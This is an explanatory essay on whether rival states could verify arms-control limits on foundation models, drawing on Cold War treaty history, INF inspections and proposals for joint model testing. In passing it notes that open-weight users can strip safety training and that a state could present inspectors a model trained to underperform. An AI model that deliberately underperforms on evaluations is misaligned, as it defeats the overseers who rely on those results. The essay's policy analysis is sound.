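# Cooperation between states on foundation models when rivals' capabilities are uncertain

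## What foundation models are and what arms control needs to know about them

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Private firms use them to draft contracts and write software. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) lists military tasks they can take on, including summarising intelligence, selecting targets, labelling geospatial imagery and automating cyber operations. Foundation models are therefore *dual-use*, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. States have reached arms-control agreements over several other dual-use technologies, including nuclear technology and rockets. A government that wanted an agreement on foundation models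 would need to know what a rival's model can do and what the rival uses it for, both of which are hard to find out.

### How developers build and adapt a model

A foundation model is physically a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by an international team, distinguishes two main stages of training.

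During pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or audio through the model. A language model typically predicts the next word. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly, and after enough corrections the weights encode general patterns of language and much information about the world. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, including data, labour and computing power.

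Post-training then refines this base model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to change or sharpen what the model does. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer fine-tuning a general model on radiological images. *The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey (2024) wrote at OpenAI, gives a military example. A model that can recognise objects in general after pre-training might be able to pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data.

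Fine-tuning is cheap because the expensive part, pre-training, is already done. The cost of training rises with the amount of data processed, and fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) took about 2.66 million GPU hours, or 180,000 per trillion tokens. Post-training took 5,000 GPU hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a chip, pre-training cost about $5.3 million and post-training $10,000. Neither sum includes earlier research and trial runs. The $10,000 also excludes the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the fine-tuning, according to Bengio and colleagues.

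That ratio is extreme. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes most of the project's GPU hours to pre-training but calls the share for post-training non-trivial. The developers spent about nine days on post-training and ran each stage several times to find good settings. They were building a general reasoning model, though, and a state that only wants to redirect a finished model has less to do. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, offers a closer comparison, between two models of 70 billion parameters each. Apertus-70B, which was trained from scratch, took about 6 million GPU hours. The developers of Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B trained an existing Llama model on a further 200 billion tokens and nearly 17 million instruction examples. This took about 76,000 GPU hours, a little over 1 percent of the Apertus figure (a rough ratio, since the chips differed). For a 9-billion-parameter model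 in the same family, further training took 1,350 GPU hours on eight chips, or about a week.

Who can do this depends on access to the weights. Many companies keep them secret and let customers use the model only through an online interface, where the company can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Hickey notes that its users can also undo the developer's safety training. Copies are easy to move, since a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a portable drive.

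A model's performance can rise without further training. Developers add software, called scaffolding, that lets models plan and use tools. They also let models spend more computing power on intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues attribute particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this second technique.

### What an arms-control agreement needs

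An agreement to limit arms needs a defined object to limit, a way to detect violations, and enough time to respond to them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 and which lasted until 2019, met these conditions fairly well. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, examined serial numbers and watched the banned systems being destroyed. Each side also had *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and intelligence it could use to check on the other without the other's help. Because a new missile takes years to design, test and field, a government that spotted cheating early had time to react.

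What states can detect has shaped what they agree to ban. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, recalls that Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley also stresses timing. He writes that a government that discovers a forbidden training run only after its rival has finished and copied the model has "information, not a warning".

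A missile suits an arms control agreement because its range is observable and stays fixed. Engine, fuel and weight determine the range, radar can track a test flight, and extending the range requires new hardware. A model has no comparable number. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions matter a great deal, because the same model can fail a task when a tester asks a bare question and succeed with better instructions, tools or a few days of fine-tuning. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do.

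Shoker and colleagues caution that even diligent testers get only a partial view of a model, because they learn only how it behaves under the prompts they had time to try. Developers are not much better placed. Unlike a missile's owner, who knows its range, they may have to find out what their model can do, because some abilities arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about how the training works.

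An agreement could instead cover something easier to observe than capability. Daley suggests the amount of computation used in a training run, since a large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. He grants that this would serve as a warning indicator and would not govern capability itself. It would also miss most fine-tuning, because a threshold high enough to single out the largest pre-training runs would not catch an adaptation that used 1 percent as much computation.

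### The three unknowns

Hickey remarks that a model fine-tuned for commercial logistics could also serve military supply chains. Suppose a company fine-tunes a foundation model on port schedules, fuel prices and customs records and sells it to shipping firms, which use it to reroute cargo when a harbour closes. The country's army then obtains a copy and fine-tunes it on military data about depot stocks, ammunition consumption and the capacity of railway lines near the border. A rival government across the border would like to know whether the army can now move faster than last year.

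First, the rival does not know exactly *what the model can do*. It can learn more by buying the commercial version, testing it on thousands of invented port closures and scoring the answers. The scores give only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because testers who were better at elicitation might get more out of it.

The rival also does not know *what the model could do after adaptation*. The army fine-tuned the model on its supply records, which the rival has never seen. The rival can fine-tune a copy on its own army's records and hope that the result is similar. *Capability uncertainty* means not knowing what a model can do, either now or after adaptation. It does not include uncertainty about the owner's intentions.

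The third unknown is *what the owner means to do with the model*. If spies delivered the army's version and testers examined it for a year, they would learn only that it plans rail movements well. An army needs good rail plans whether it is invading a neighbour, reinforcing its own frontier or bringing food to flooded provinces. Shoker and colleagues point out more generally that possession of AI does not predict how a state intends to use it. Part of this unknown is *dual-use ambiguity*, the difficulty of telling whether a state is using a dual-use technology for military purposes at all. The corresponding measure is *distinguishability*, how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use.

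Keeping the three doubts separate is useful because progress on one can leave the others unresolved. A government that knows a missile's range, and knows that the range cannot change overnight, mainly has to worry about the owner's intentions. With the logistics model, all three doubts remain, and they reinforce each other. A rival that suspects hostile intentions is likely to assume the most capable adaptation it can imagine.

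### The security dilemma and the "GPT dilemma"

Scholars of international relations have long studied such suspicions. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that, with no authority above states to make and enforce laws, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, whether or not it means them harm. In one of his examples, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended. The dilemma is milder for a state that could survive a rival's cheating, because it has what Jervis called "a margin of time and error" and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. Cooperation is also easier where defence has the advantage over attack and where states can tell defensive forces from offensive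 ones.

Hickey applied this line of thought to AI in July 2024. He calls the problem the "GPT dilemma", initials that fit both OpenAI's models and "general-purpose technology", the category in which he places foundation models. He argued that these models will make the civilian economy more productive and strengthen armed forces at the same time, so states will want them everywhere. To judge whether another state is a threat, a government must then work out what that state is using its models for. In his view, the government must establish whether a capability is military at all before it asks Jervis's question of whether the capability is offensive or defensive.

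In his account, foundation models do badly on that test because they tend to combine low distinguishability with high *integration*, meaning wide use across a state's armed forces and economy. He finds this difficulty at every stage from a model's inputs to its deployment. Uncertainty about capabilities makes it worse, because a rival may know where a missile is and how far it flies, but it does not know what a model could do in another setting or after fine-tuning on particular data.

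Hickey's paper is a conceptual argument and measures none of this. In 2024 he thought armed forces had integrated foundation models very little, because military use requires reliability, extensive testing and new training for personnel. The army in the logistics example would have to connect the model to its depots and persuade its quartermasters to trust it, which could take far longer than the fine-tuning.

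### Four views of what states can do

Some writers argue that states should limit conduct instead of models, because limits on models cannot be verified. States would struggle to gather enough information to notice cheating (the *detection problem*) without access that reveals secrets outside the agreement (the *disclosure problem*). Hickey and others think that testing and inspection can make rival models understandable enough for agreements, possibly through *joint assessment*, in which two or more states share the design, the work or the results of a test. Shoker and colleagues would begin with *confidence-building measures*, which are usually voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between states without limiting their arms. Another view is that secrecy and a technical lead protect a state better than any disclosure. Daley, who favours monitoring, concedes that a state with a large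 and lasting lead would have little incentive to take part in it.

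## The view that limits on models cannot be verified and that states should limit conduct instead

Arms control is possible for dual-use technologies, as the agreements on rockets and nuclear technology show. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states reach agreements on some of these technologies but not others. They are pessimistic about military AI because they think a state could not confirm a rival's compliance without seeing secrets that the rival would refuse to show, even after governments understood the technology better. They suggest that states focus on what others do with AI and worry less about what others possess.

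### Distinguishability and integration

The two measures that Hickey applied to foundation models in 2024, distinguishability and integration, first appeared together in this work. Distinguishability depends on four attributes. The first is a technology's physical properties. An observer can tell a battleship from a freighter by its guns and armour, but some biological agents with both peaceful and military uses are microscopic. The second is the development pathway, because a weapon that needs its own equipment and production methods is harder to pass off as a civilian product. The third is deployment, which can reveal a weapon when, for example, an army buries missiles in hardened silos while a space agency launches from open pads. The fourth is the speed of conversion. If a factory needs years to switch from civilian to military output, other states have years to notice.

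The harder it is to tell a technology's military and civilian uses apart, the more closely states have to inspect it, which is the detection problem. How much damage inspection does depends on the technology's integration, which is greater when it performs many tasks in the armed forces and the economy and when each additional unit is cheap. An inspector who enters a drone factory to check for armed drones also sees how the country builds its unarmed ones, how many more it could produce in a war, and perhaps a power system that a commercial competitor would like to copy. Widely used equipment also tends to be kept near other equipment, which inspectors may see too. Nuclear technology is more isolated, so a tour of an enrichment plant reveals little about a country's tanks.

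Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They checked their list against the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time and appear more than once, so the study covers 29 episodes. They scored each episode high or low on both measures.

| | Low integration | High integration |
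|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Few obstacles. 2 episodes: long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Severe but manageable disclosure problem. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Low distinguishability** | Severe but often surmountable detection problem. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | "Dead zone" with both problems. 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

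Warships illustrate the top right of the table. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could see what shipyards were building. Nuclear technology, at the bottom left, needed inspectors because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments could accept inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because they would learn little about anything other than nuclear technology. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but did not mention any wider military risk. In the dead zone, states agreed only on the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of verification.

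### Rockets and anti-satellite weapons

Long-range rockets and space technology moved in opposite directions in the table around 1970. The same two governments negotiated over both, so comparing them holds some of the politics constant.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences. The freeze would have been hard to verify because the same rocket could carry a warhead or a satellite. According to a 1962 US intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The American plan would have required each side to declare every factory that made missiles or space boosters, announce each launch, let observers examine the vehicle beforehand, and account for its boosters so that it could not stockpile them for conversion into missiles. The Soviet Union refused. American officials also had doubts,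 because inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have revealed details of US designs.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and military missiles had become clearly different. Space launchers had grown larger, still used liquid fuel and needed days of preparation on well-known pads. Military missiles had to be ready at short notice and were kept in hardened silos, and later on mobile launchers. A 1971 US estimate easily distinguished the two. In the SALT I and SALT II negotiations of that decade, the United States dropped its demand for inspections, and it and the Soviet Union accepted limits on intercontinental missiles.

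The military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites performed few functions, and observers could often infer something about their purpose from their orbits. In 1966 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans such weapons and contains no verification provisions. During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Meanwhile, armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and other businesses also began to use them.

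The superpowers then failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. In the talks of 1978–79, Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the US Space Shuttle among the banned systems. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to devise a way for the Soviet side to confirm this. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same governments signed SALT II in June of that year, so worsening relations do not explain the failure well.

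The United States refused new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. During the last round of talks, in 1987–89, American officials stressed that a ban would need on-site inspection. But they would not accept the security risks of inspecting space systems, even though they had just agreed to intrusive inspections of missiles in the INF Treaty.

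Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a competing explanation of the rocket case. They attribute the success of SALT I to reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's silos without asking permission. Vaynman also argues, with Volpe, that the rockets became easier to tell apart whether or not the satellites' cameras improved. The two changes are hard to separate because they came at about the same time and because silos are distinctive only to a state that can photograph them from above.

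If better instruments made missile limits possible, better ways of monitoring chips or testing models might make limits on models possible too. But if the rockets themselves had to change before states could agree on limits, military models would first have to become visibly different from civilian ones. Such a change is also not permanent. Vaynman and Volpe note that China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers, and that Iran used solid-fuelled rockets for both satellite and missile tests in 2022.

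### When access is both too little and too much

People often explain the rarity of arms control by the fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by letting the other side look. They ask why governments so seldom do so, and answer with a model in which state A watches state B, which has promised not to arm. B keeps its promise to A if

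δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in a given period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is its cost. W is B's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the new arms, V is B's payoff if A catches and punishes it, S is the two sides' combined surplus from the deal, and δ is a discount on future gains. The left-hand side is what B stands to lose if it is caught cheating, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat.

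More access raises τ, so the inequality sets a minimum level of access. But more access also raises what A could gain by breaking the deal and using what its inspectors learned to attack B or out-arm it, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose B has ten data centres and promises not to use them to fine-tune models for planning attacks. B would gain 30 points by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught, so it complies only if the chance of detection is at least 75 percent. A's satellites and spies alone give a 20 percent chance of detection, and each data centre that B opens to inspectors adds 8 percentage points. Each open centre also shows A where B's military computing is weak, which would be worth 3 points to A in a conflict. Keeping the deal is worth 16 points to A.

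| Data centres open | Chance of detection | B's expected gain from cheating | Value to A of what inspectors learn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | +6.0 | 15 | B cheats |
| 6 | 68% | +2.8 | 18 | B cheats, and A would also break the deal |
| 7 | 76% | −0.4 | 21 | B would comply, but A breaks the deal |

Six open data centres are too few to deter B from cheating but more than B can safely open. If each inspection gave away 2 points instead of 3, B could open seven centres and the deal would hold. It would also hold with five if A's satellites and spies provided 40 percent by themselves. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away nothing, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They name three things that help in practice: a trusted third party that reports only on compliance, sensors that work from a distance, and open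 societies, which have fewer secrets for an inspector to discover by accident.

Coe and Vaynman look for the trade-off in the Cold War, in the great-power negotiations between the world wars and in Iraq. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq shows why a state with no forbidden weapons might still turn inspectors away. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown and reportedly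 had agents among the inspectors. Senior American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might meet the same reaction.

An offer of inspections can be as misleading as a refusal. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe on its own territory, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse.

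### The four attributes of a fine-tuned model

Vaynman and Volpe discuss AI only in their conclusion and do not assess it on each attribute. The commercial logistics model from the previous section, which an army fine-tuned on its own supply records, can serve as a test case.

The army's copy is not physically different from the commercial version. The two files are about the same size and run on the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe expected any sign of military use to be hidden in a system's source code. Foundation models are harder to inspect, because the two versions may have identical code and differ in billions of numbers whose meaning an inspector cannot simply read.

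The civilian and military versions of a model share the same pre-training, so their *development pathway* is the same until the last step. Only the fine-tuning data differ, and the army keeps those secret. A nuclear weapons programme can also look peaceful until late, but it has to produce fissile material, and inspectors can watch the few plants that do this. An army that already has a model needs no comparable plant to fine-tune it.

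*Deployment* gives an observer more evidence. Foreign intelligence services may notice when the army links the model to its depots or tests it in exercises. They would then learn that the army uses AI in its logistics, but probably not which version it runs or how good that version is.

Models differ most from older weapons in *speed of conversion*. Battleships took years to build, and Coe and Vaynman quote a British Admiralty official who in 1921 expected to hear of any new one before long. An army can fine-tune a small model in about a week, so an inspector's certification that a data centre is purely civilian could be out of date a week later. The army would take longer to put the new version to use.

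Integration is less settled than these four attributes. Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI is "poised to become" highly integrated, but Hickey saw little military integration in 2024. A technology with wide civilian but narrow military use resembles chemicals, which Vaynman and Volpe place outside the dead zone. States agreed on inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, after chemical companies pressed for limits to protect their trade secrets. If AI still resembles chemicals in this way, inspections would reveal less about a country's armed forces now than they will after those forces have widely adopted the models.

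### How well the historical record fits AI

Vaynman and Volpe's dataset contains only weapons and the platforms that carry them, so it leaves out components, enabling technologies, logistics and means of production. They list twelve examples of excluded technologies, including semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers, and score ten of them as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They know of no agreement that limits any of the twelve, so including these technologies would have made their theory look stronger. Vaynman and Volpe thought this would mislead readers, because states had little to gain from limiting things like electricity.

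That caution is sensible, but it weakens their conclusion about AI. They call AI an enabling technology, which their rules would exclude from the dataset, so they are extrapolating from weapons. It is still unknown whether states with a strong common interest could agree to limit an enabling technology, since by this account they have seldom had such an interest.

The dead zone is also small, with five episodes, and the scores involve a good deal of judgement. Vaynman and Volpe weighed the attributes against one another and then reduced each technology to high or low. They rate aircraft as highly distinguishable, for example, but Coe and Vaynman cite interwar British and American officials who could not draw a line between civil and military aviation and saw this as an obstacle to limiting air forces. Moving early aircraft into the dead zone would help the theory, because no agreement on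 air forces emerged, but it would also show how much the classification depends on who does the scoring and when.

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately isolate the effect of technology from politics, and do not claim that technology decides the outcome. Daley points out that efforts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed because of ordinary political disputes, including those over export controls and biodefence. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that the uncertainty created by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

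Daley's article, published in August 2026 in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, applies both works to AI. He places the large computing clusters that developers use for training between missiles and biotechnology. Other states can see a cluster from outside, but it may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor checking how much computation a training run had used could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

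Daley argues that the detection and disclosure problems make each other worse. A state that fears what its rival will infer from its data shares less of it. The rival then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first state more fearful. Better analysis can speed up this cycle. Software that can detect a forbidden training run in chip records might also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments, and the rival could store the records and analyze them again later with better systems.

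Domestic opponents of an agreement can add to the pressure. In the debates over a nuclear test ban, opponents argued that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining risk as a reason to reject the ban.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means building monitoring systems that separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what information has left the building. In the numerical example, this would reduce the 3 points that each open data centre gives away. Daley says that whether such a system would work against a determined state is conjecture.

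### Limiting conduct

Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest rules about behaviour whose effects other states can observe. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, an early example from their dataset, prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. A comparable rule for AI might forbid attacks on hospitals' computer networks, whatever software carried them out. States could learn that a hospital's records had disappeared without inspecting a data centre. Fine-tuning would matter much less, because the rule would not depend on what a model could do.

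Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that limiting conduct lets other states respond only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable where the alternative is a limit that nobody can verify. Whether it is tolerable depends largely on the kind of damage. A government can survive the loss of a port's booking system and retaliate afterwards, and the prospect of retaliation may deter the attack. But it may not survive losing its missile-warning radars during a crisis. Rules on conduct therefore suit a state that has what Jervis called a margin of time and error, and they protect least against a sudden attack that would remove that margin.

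Limits on conduct also work only where outsiders can detect the conduct and trace it to a particular state. The victim of a cyberattack may see the damage and still not know who caused it. Rules about how a state makes decisions are even harder to check. The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a missile launch looks the same from abroad whether an officer or a model ordered it. To check such a rule, an inspector would need access to nuclear command systems, which governments guard even more closely than their data centres.

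## The view that testing and inspection can make rival models understandable enough for agreements

Long-range rockets became suitable for arms control once military missiles and space launchers looked and behaved differently. Hickey thinks governments and companies could change foundation models in a similar way. He accepts that the models are widely integrated and hard to classify, but argues that the technology is young and that outsiders can tell civilian from military use more easily at some stages of a model's development than at others. States could make their first agreements about those stages and use testing and inspection to see the other stages more clearly.

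### What an outsider can learn at each stage

Hickey sorts a model's development into four factors, which often overlap in time: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

The *inputs* are data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, because developers keep the details secret and the weights are easy to copy. Data are nearly as hard, but an inspector would learn more from fine-tuning data than from pre-training data, because a large sample of the internet could serve any purpose, while a file of ammunition stocks suggests military use. Outsiders can learn the most from computing power, because satellites and sensors may detect a large training run's heat and water consumption. Hickey also expects weapons in the field to run on durable older chips rather than the newest, so the type of chip is some evidence of its purpose, except when an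 army uses ordinary data centres for planning or research.

The more general a model is, the less a rival can infer about its intended use from its capabilities. Long-term planning helps military planners and car manufacturers alike, so a rival cannot infer from a high score on a planning test which of them the developer had in mind. Hickey therefore wants researchers to write tests for specifically military tasks. Such tests were uncommon in 2024. A rival would learn more from a test of whether a model can find missile launchers in satellite images than from a general reasoning score.

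For *use cases*, Hickey looks at the whole system around the model, including its software and any weapon it controls. Military hardware is the only item in his framework that he rates as highly distinguishable. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defence system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones. He recounts that Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy it in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's own missiles. A foundation model might learn to predict the paths of longer-range missiles, which would make the system's limits less clear, but the interceptors would still need new hardware to reach them.

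Military deployment is easier to distinguish from civilian deployment where armed forces need specialised models. A drone has little room for chips and cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so its software differs from that of an office assistant. Military planners and weapons designers face neither constraint. Hickey expects civilian and military models to be most alike in scientific and engineering research.

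Outsiders can thus see the chips at the start of the process and the weapons at the end better than they can see the model itself.

### The ratio of military to civilian gain

Hickey expresses the link between the two sectors as a ratio, y/x, where x is the percentage by which models improve in civilian use and y is the resulting percentage improvement in military capabilities. A ratio close to 1 means that nearly every civilian advance also strengthens the armed forces, so distinguishability is low. In 2024 he judged the ratio to be low.

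Suppose a new version of the commercial logistics model lets shipping firms move 20 percent more cargo with the same ships, so x is 20. The army has the same version, but its officers still check every plan by hand, and it moves only 2 percent more supplies. The ratio of military to civilian gain is 0.1. A few years later, the army has connected its depots and retrained its staff. Another 20 percent civilian gain now comes with a 16 percent military gain, which raises the ratio to 0.8.

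These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a rival would not know. It can read about the civilian gain in the company's advertising, but if it knows only that the ratio lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the military gain could be anywhere from 2 to 16 percent, and a cautious government will plan for 16. Inspections that narrowed this range would be useful even if the ratio itself stayed the same.

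Hickey does not say how to measure the ratio, and a single figure would not show the large differences between tasks. A model that writes software may be almost as useful to an army as to a bank, but may not improve the army's tanks at all. The ratio also depends on who pays for the technology. Hickey notes that Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, at times received up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA, and designed its products to suit them. AI companies earn most of their revenue from civilian customers, so their models need more adaptation before an army can use them.

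### Hickey's four proposals

Hickey first suggests *red lines*, which are bans on a few especially dangerous abilities. One candidate is self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Rivals might both fear this, and the INF Treaty, which covered only one class of missile, is a precedent for a narrow ban. Hickey acknowledges that the United States and China had reached no consensus on shared risks when he wrote. Bans on abilities are also hard to check, because test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

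He also proposes *information sharing*, in which states exchange the results of evaluations and of red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful or unexpected behaviour. This is easy for public models, since anyone can test them, but harder for military ones. Hickey gives the example of a state whose model could track a rival's mobile nuclear launchers, and which might well hide that result. The rival counts on those launchers surviving a first strike, so this is the kind of ability it would most want to know about. Hickey would start with allies and, between the United States and China, with less sensitive subjects.

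*National technical means aided by AI* would not require such generosity. Satellites and cheap sensors now produce more data than analysts can examine, and a foundation model could combine images, infrared readings and radio signals and pick out what matters. To deceive it, a state would have to falsify every kind of evidence consistently. Hickey considers this probably the most promising approach, although he found little research on it. He leaves open whether the benefit will outweigh the harm from the many convincing fakes that the same models can generate. Better sensing might also detect a model's effects without identifying the model, for example by showing that an army's supply trains have become more punctual but not which model scheduled them.

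The last proposal is to *limit weapons platforms* instead of models. Hickey thinks this is more practical because models are becoming more general, while missiles and drones remain specialised. States could restrict which weapons foundation models may control, or revise existing arms agreements to account for what the models add. Hickey points out that the first option would be hard to verify, since an inspector could hardly confirm which model a weapon was running when its owner can easily change the software. A cap on the number of drones, whatever their software, would avoid that problem, but it would not cover cyber operations, logistics and planning, which need no distinctive hardware.

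### A "Digital Treaty on Open Skies"

Hickey's most ambitious form of information sharing borrows from the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military forces. Members agreed on the equipment in advance and limited the cameras' resolution to about 30 centimetres, enough to recognise a tank but not to study it closely. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

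Under a digital version, states would inspect one another's foundation models through structured evaluations and red-teaming. The rival in the logistics example might bring several hundred invented supply problems, watch the army's model solve them and score the plans. The rival would learn roughly how good the model was without receiving its weights or the army's records. Hickey proposes that allies try this first.

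The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War for settling a technical dispute by measuring together. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but doubts about verification delayed the treaty's ratification for years. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of having "likely" violated the limit, according to an op-ed in The Moscow Times (2018). In 1987 negotiators agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each side took on-site measurements of an explosion on the other's territory in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

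Testing a model gives less dependable evidence than studying an explosion, because the host could present a weaker version than the one its army uses, or one trained to do badly on certain questions. A visiting tester also sees only the models that the host declares, whereas an observation aircraft passed over places that its host might have preferred to exclude.

### How the INF Treaty was verified

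Hickey's main example is the INF Treaty, because both sides let inspectors in and still protected most of their secrets. The Soviet Union had refused inspections in the 1970s for fear of espionage. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it took effect in June 1988.

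Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union first declared where they kept their missiles and launchers. Inspectors checked these lists in 1988 and later made further visits at short notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors under this and later treaties relied mostly on counting and measuring lengths. The search for secret sites was left to satellites and spies. Radar also helped, because a state that wanted to improve a banned missile would have to test it over a banned range. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20, its main intermediate-range missile, in May 1991.

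*INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes how each country could station up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants. The Soviet team went to Magna in Utah and the Americans to Votkinsk in Russia, which still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20. The Americans lived outside the plant and were not allowed to enter it. They made sure that anything large enough to hold a banned missile left through a monitored gate, where they measured it and, if necessary, X-rayed it. They could so check what came out of the plant without learning much about the work inside, which is the separation that Daley wants for data centres.

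| INF measure | Closest counterpart for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared missile sites and numbers | Declared data centres, with numbers and types of chips | A count of chips does not show what they are running |
| Serial numbers | A digital fingerprint of a model's file | Any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and the state may keep other versions |
| Watching missiles being destroyed | Watching a file being deleted | Another copy may exist |
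| Monitored factory gate | A device that records all data entering and leaving a cluster | Someone can carry a model out on a portable drive |
| Radar tracking of test flights | None | A state can test a model indoors |

Measures that apply to hardware carry over best. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that treaty inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently. Researchers have no comparable way to examine an AI system and detect harmful outcomes in advance.

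The INF Treaty was bilateral, but many of the missiles it covered stood in allied countries, and *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that inspectors needed those countries' consent. A bilateral agreement on AI would raise a similar problem, because companies run models in data centres abroad and the host governments would have to admit a rival's inspectors.

Detecting a suspected violation did not save the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The right to inspect expired in 2001, but the United States still discovered what it considered a forbidden Russian missile, the 9M729, and began raising the matter in 2013. Russia denied any violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the treaty's commission for such disputes met in November 2016 and made no progress. Baker tentatively concludes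 that American monitoring was adequate. If so, the treaty failed because the two governments could not resolve a violation that the United States had found.

### Verifying chips and data centres

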